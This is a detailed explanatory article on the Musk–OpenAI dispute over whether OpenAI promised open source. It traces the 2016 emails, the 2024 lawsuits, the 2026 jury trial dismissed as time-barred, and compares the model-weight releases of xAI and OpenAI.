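The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, defended closed models on other grounds. "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" he asked Marc Andreessen, a fellow investor who favoured open source. According to Fortune (2024), Khosla was concerned about an economic and technological war with China. National security does not fit neatly under either motive in Musk's complaint, because it can be a reason to keep a technology from rivals regardless of profit. Musk had raised a similar worry about China in 2017.

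On 5 March OpenAI published its reply, signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues. They wrote that "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and quoted the middle of Sutskever's 2016 email and Musk's answer, "Yup". They argued that OpenAI was serving its mission by making its tools widely available. Their examples included Albania, which was using the tools to speed up its EU accession, and Iceland, which was using GPT-4 to preserve its language.

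In its reply, OpenAI argued that "open" had never required it to share the science. It did not argue that it had kept GPT-4's design secret for safety, which would have answered the complaint directly. OpenAI also wrote about AGI without saying whether GPT-4 counted as AGI. If it didn't, what Musk had understood about AGI would not by itself explain why OpenAI had closed a weaker system. Sutskever's email addresses weaker systems better than OpenAI's summary of it does, because he had written that OpenAI should start being less open as it got closer to building AI.

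Musk replied on X, "Change your name," and then, "To ClosedAI and I will drop the lawsuit," according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Move to Dismiss Elon Musk’s Lawsuit*. He also posted a doctored photograph of Altman wearing a "ClosedAI" visitor's badge and wrote that OpenAI needed to "stop living a lie", according to NDTV. Later that month, after Musk announced that his own company would open-source its chatbot, someone suggested that OpenAI do the same. He replied, "OpenAI is a lie," according to PhoneArena's *Elon Musk*.

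The offer was surely a joke, since changing its name would not have made OpenAI disclose anything about GPT-4 or return any money. But in these replies Musk did not dispute the "Yup" or point to his complaint's safety exception, which was his best answer.

In court, OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" and said the Founding Agreement was a fiction, as Fortune (2024) reported. Musk withdrew the suit before any judge had ruled on that dispute. He did so without giving a reason on 11 June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case. He kept the right to sue again, and that August he filed a new case in federal court.

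### Whether "Yup" contradicts the lawsuit

Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog that follows AI litigation, called Musk's reply perhaps the biggest "smoking gun" among his emails. But the blog described him as agreeing not to open-source OpenAI's models "for safety reasons", which would not contradict his lawsuit. The agreement alleged in the complaint allowed secrecy for safety, and Sutskever's argument had started from the danger of a hard takeoff. Musk could have accepted that argument in 2016 and still objected in 2024 to secrecy for Microsoft's benefit. Will Knight of Wired, however, thought the reply seemed to contradict the lawsuit.

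The rest of the email is a problem for Musk because Sutskever put no condition on keeping the science private. GPT-4's architecture and training method, which Musk accused OpenAI of hiding, are part of that science. If Musk agreed to Sutskever's sentence as written, he agreed in advance to most of what he later called a breach, whatever OpenAI's motive.

Musk's other replies damage his lawsuit less than they damage his public account of OpenAI. Brockman's answer for Wired and the draft Charter both cited safety, so they fit the exception in the complaint reasonably well. But from December 2022 Musk told the public that OpenAI was founded to be open source, usually without mentioning any exception, although he had at least three times approved messages in which its leaders expected to share less.

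The timing of his complaints is some evidence in his favour. He did not object in 2019 when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, but he did in 2020 when Microsoft got privileged access to GPT-3. In 2022 and 2023 he nearly always paired "closed source" with profit or with Microsoft. This pattern suits someone who minded commercial secrecy but tolerated secrecy meant to prevent misuse. He could also have behaved this way if he mainly resented OpenAI for growing rich without him and found its name convenient to attack.

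## Musk's account tested in court and by his own company, 2024–2026

Musk filed his new case in federal court on 5 August 2024, eight weeks after withdrawing the first, and gave openness a smaller part in it. In February he had listed open source as a term of the Founding Agreement, but he now alleged that Altman had won him over with a nonprofit structure that would guarantee a focus on safety and openness. His main accusation was that the founders had betrayed the nonprofit, and openness had become one of the benefits that the nonprofit structure was supposed to bring.

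When a jury in Oakland heard the case in April and May 2026, Musk's legal claims had almost nothing to do with open source. According to Reuters' *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot* (2026), the claims included breach of charitable trust (using a charity's assets for something other than their purpose) and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, a return to nonprofit status, and the removal of Altman and Brockman as officers. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* puts the damages at up to $134 billion and adds that he wanted to undo the for-profit conversion OpenAI had completed the previous October. Neither article's list of demands includes an order to publish research, which he had asked for in his first complaint.

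Musk still told the jury that he gave OpenAI his money, time and reputation because of its nonprofit and open-source mission, according to *Live updates*, local broadcaster KTVU's daily record of the trial.

Between the filing and the trial, Musk also tried to buy OpenAI. On 10 February 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls the company. The bidders included xAI, the for-profit company he started in 2023, which makes the chatbot Grok. In a statement released by his lawyer Marc Toberoff, Musk said it was time for OpenAI to return to being the "open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was" and that the bidders would make sure of it, but he did not name any model he would release.

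Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told the jury that the offer surprised him. For-profit investors were trying to acquire the nonprofit, which to him "felt contradictory to the spirit of this lawsuit", as Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge. He said the board refused because it did not think one person should control the mission.

### What Musk said about the name

Musk, the first witness, testified on 28 April that the founders had discussed several names and that he thought OpenAI made sense "because the 'open' in OpenAI represents open source", according to the live reports of Lopatto and Robertson (2026). He said he would have created a nonprofit open-source foundation with or without Altman and Brockman.

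At the trial, Musk also repeated the reasoning he had given CNBC in 2023, that the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) points out that "charity", the word Musk repeatedly used for OpenAI in court, does not appear in the 2015 launch post. The post does not use the term "open source" either. Musk has explained the name this way consistently since 2023, but repeating the explanation under oath adds little to what is known about 2015.

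Later that day Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also questioned OpenAI's account of the name. She told its lawyers that they seemed to be suggesting the name did not refer to open source, which might conflict with what OpenAI had said in another case. She advised them to check the "prosecution history" and warned them not to take inconsistent positions in front of her. "Prosecution history" usually means the record of a patent or trademark application, so she was probably thinking of OpenAI's trademark suit against Open Artificial Intelligence, which had also come before her. If OpenAI once relied on the open-source meaning to defend its trademark, denying that meaning in 2026 was at least as convenient for OpenAI as insisting on it was for Musk.

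### The emails in cross-examination

William Savitt, the lawyer for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, showed Musk the old emails on 30 April, including Altman's plan for an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source and Musk's "Yup" to Sutskever. Reuters reported that Savitt repeatedly showed him messages in which the other founders discussed closing the technology at some point or making money from it. Musk answered that Altman and others had assured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

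This answer addresses the money but not the move away from openness. Musk had a better answer in the safety exception of his first complaint, but neither Reuters nor The Verge quoted him giving it.

Savitt then asked whether xAI had open-sourced its advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026).

At the end of the cross-examination, Savitt asked about a 2020 conversation with Altman. Musk testified that he had told Altman the Microsoft deal made OpenAI look "hypocritical" and that it should at least change its name. He said Altman had assured him that OpenAI was staying on mission, so he did not sue. If he remembered this correctly, he asked for a new name in private more than three years before he made the "ClosedAI" offer on X, which supports his sincerity. The testimony was less helpful to his lawsuit, because it meant that he had complained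 to Altman about openness four years before he went to court.

Safety was the only reason everyone accepted for OpenAI to withhold things, but it barely came up at the trial. Musk's lawyers wanted an expert witness to discuss the risk that AI could end humanity. The judge refused, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She also found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field. In the "Yup" email, Sutskever had argued from the danger of a hard takeoff. Under the judge's ruling, the jury could consider what Musk had agreed to, but it would hear no expert evidence on whether the danger was serious enough to justify it.

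### Secrecy at Tesla

The most useful new evidence about Musk's attitude to openness concerned his plan to move OpenAI into Tesla. His "Andrej is exactly right" email of February 2018 had left it unclear whether he objected to secrecy when its purpose was competitive. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that the merger would have brought a budget of a billion dollars a year and that the work would have had to be secret. KTVU quoted Brockman on Musk's reason: "He said shareholders wouldn't like it. It had to be done in secret."

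Some of that secrecy would therefore have meant withholding information from Tesla's own shareholders, which is different from not publishing papers. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), the jury saw an email in which Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, complained that the others had not grasped the benefits of "burying this in Tesla for stealth advantage". In another, she listed the "option to bury" among Tesla's attractions.

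Brockman has a strong motive to remember Musk as secretive, because he is a defendant and Musk's lawyers put his stake in OpenAI at $30 billion. Zilis had no such motive, since she wrote her emails at the time, while promoting Musk's plan, and Musk's own side called her as a witness. But the emails are in her words, and nobody has produced a message in which Musk himself asks for stealth.

Safety doesn't seem to explain the secrecy either. Lopatto and Field reported testimony that when Musk told OpenAI's staff in February 2018 that he was leaving, he said he would not work on safety at Tesla and would concentrate on catching up with DeepMind. Brockman remembered him arguing that there was no point in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Josh Achiam, then a young researcher and now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that he told Musk in front of everyone that racing to AGI was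 reckless, and that Musk called him a jackass. Musk's lawyer brought out that Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million. Still, Brockman and Achiam describe the same attitude, which makes it unlikely that Musk wanted a secret laboratory because he thought open research was dangerous.

Musk could reasonably argue that a charity generally owes the public more openness than a carmaker does, but that argument is awkward here because he planned to put the charity's researchers and their work inside the carmaker.

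### OpenAI's case on openness

In his opening statement, Savitt said there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever or open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The emails released so far contain no such promise, though the word "everything" makes the claim easier to defend. Altman did say in 2015 that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but he was speaking to a journalist, Steven Levy, not Musk. Musk's first complaint had not alleged a promise to release everything.

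Brockman went further. According to KTVU, he answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there, and "Yes" when asked whether it open-sources some today. Taken literally, his first answer is wrong. OpenAI released Gym, a toolkit for training and comparing AI programs, with its source code in April 2016, and its mission page from around 2017 said it gave away open-source software tools. Brockman may have been thinking only of major AI systems, or KTVU may have shortened the exchange. Either way, his contrast for the jury between a closed OpenAI under Musk and a more open one now holds only if "technology" is defined narrowly.

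Altman testified that Musk wanted total control of any for-profit at first, and that OpenAI was founded partly because no one person should control AGI. He also told Microsoft's lawyer that if OpenAI withheld research from the market for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get to sell it either. Sutskever, who wrote the definition of "open" that Musk accepted in 2016, also testified. Lopatto's posts on his testimony cover Altman's firing, Musk's demand for shares and the Tesla plan, which Sutskever said would "kill a dream", but not what he had meant by "open".

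OpenAI's certificate of incorporation came up in the closing arguments on 14 May. The original 2015 version committed the nonprofit to seek to open-source technology "when applicable". According to KTVU's summary, OpenAI publicly amended the certificate in 2022 to remove the open-source language. KTVU attributes to Altman the explanation that OpenAI did not want to accelerate its competitors' progress. The year is less certain than if it came from the filing itself, because its source is a reporter's notes of a lawyer's speech.

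The explanation matters more than the date, because a wish not to help competitors sounds like the commercial secrecy that Musk had complained of. But someone who fears a race to build dangerous AI could also want to avoid speeding up competitors. As with GPT-4, it's hard to tell how much each motive counted. The word "publicly" was probably the more damaging part for Musk, because he could have found a public amendment and objected to it at the time.

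Sarah Eddy, who shared the closing argument with Savitt, argued that if Musk really believed AGI had to come from a nonprofit open-source company, he would have launched his own competitor, xAI, as one. Instead, she told the jurors, "He launched it as a for-profit."

Musk had already answered half of this, testifying that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial and that he objected to turning a charity into one. That view is consistent with owning for-profit companies. But it does not address xAI's closed models, about which he had told the jury only "it will". If the point of open source was to stop a few companies from controlling AI, those models are a problem too, whatever xAI's legal form.

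### A verdict about timing

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. KTVU gives the time limit as two to three years, depending on the claim. Counting back from August 2024 puts the cutoff in 2022 or 2021.

Musk's side had tried to show that the injury occurred within that period. He testified that neither Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 nor its $2 billion investment in 2021 broke the charitable trust, and that the founders had "looted" the nonprofit only in 2023. According to PBS, he described gradually losing confidence in the founders and concluding in late 2022 that they were "betraying their promise". Eddy replied that any trust had ended when Musk stopped contributing in September 2020.

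A case built mainly on openness would have done even worse on timing, because Musk had tweeted in September 2020 that licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft looked like "the opposite of open". He also testified that he complained to Altman that year. This may be one reason his lawyers focused on the money, although the size of Microsoft's later investment would have led them to do so anyway.

Neither the jurors nor the judge decided whether the founders had promised open source, what exceptions they had allowed, or whether OpenAI broke any such promise. Musk wrote on social media that he would appeal. He would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before he could get a ruling on any of those questions.

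### What xAI and OpenAI have released

On 11 March 2024, eleven days after filing his first lawsuit, Musk announced that xAI would open-source Grok that week, and it did. xAI has been slower to open-source its models since then. The table lists the main weight releases by xAI, and by OpenAI since August 2025.

| Model | Launched | Weights released | Delay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 (xAI) | November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | About four months | Apache 2.0 |
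| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | About a year | xAI's own licence |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | None | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 29 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 | None | Apache 2.0 |

Musk released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell what they download. He did so sooner than the delay of about six months that he had suggested to Lex Fridman. The release contained the raw model, before the extra training that makes a chatbot, and did not include the training data.

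Musk took twice as long as he had suggested to release Grok-2, which he called Grok 2.5 at its release, and he attached more conditions to it. The licence forbids using the model or its output to train other large AI models, except to adapt Grok-2 itself. At the trial, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's models in training its own, and said it was "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own.

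Musk also promised in February 2025 that xAI would open each version of Grok once its successor was fully out, which would have made Grok 3 due soon after Grok 4 launched that July. In August 2025 he said Grok 3 would be opened in about six months, around February 2026. On the witness stand two months after that, he still answered "No" about the advanced versions, so unless he was overlooking Grok 3, he had missed both dates.

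In July 2026 xAI made the source code of Grok Build, a tool for software developers, available to anyone, according to Jin's *Исходный код Grok Build Илона Маска открыли для всех. Лимиты сброшены* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. This is open source in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't keep the promise Musk made in court, because a tool's code is not a model's weights. The following month the company, now called SpaceXAI after its merger into SpaceX, launched Grok 4.6 as its flagship, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

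Delay matters because other developers keep improving their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by a little over four months, measured by the length of task they can handle. A company that releases a model after a year is therefore probably releasing one weaker than what people can already download. The company gives up little by doing so, and the release doesn't do much to spread the power of AI more widely.

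The zeros in the table also make OpenAI look more open than it is, but for a different reason. OpenAI built the gpt-oss models for release, and two days later it launched its flagship, GPT-5, as a closed model. The gpt-oss models were the first language models whose weights it had released since GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2025, Altman had conceded on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the top priority. xAI releases the weights of its flagship models only once they are old, while OpenAI releases those of smaller models immediately and has never released the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

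Under a strict definition, neither company's models are open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, expects developers to describe a model's training data in enough detail for others to build an equivalent. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that met that requirement. Musk had told Fridman in 2023 that most of the work in making a model goes into sorting good data from bad, and xAI did not release that part of its work on Grok-1 and Grok-2.
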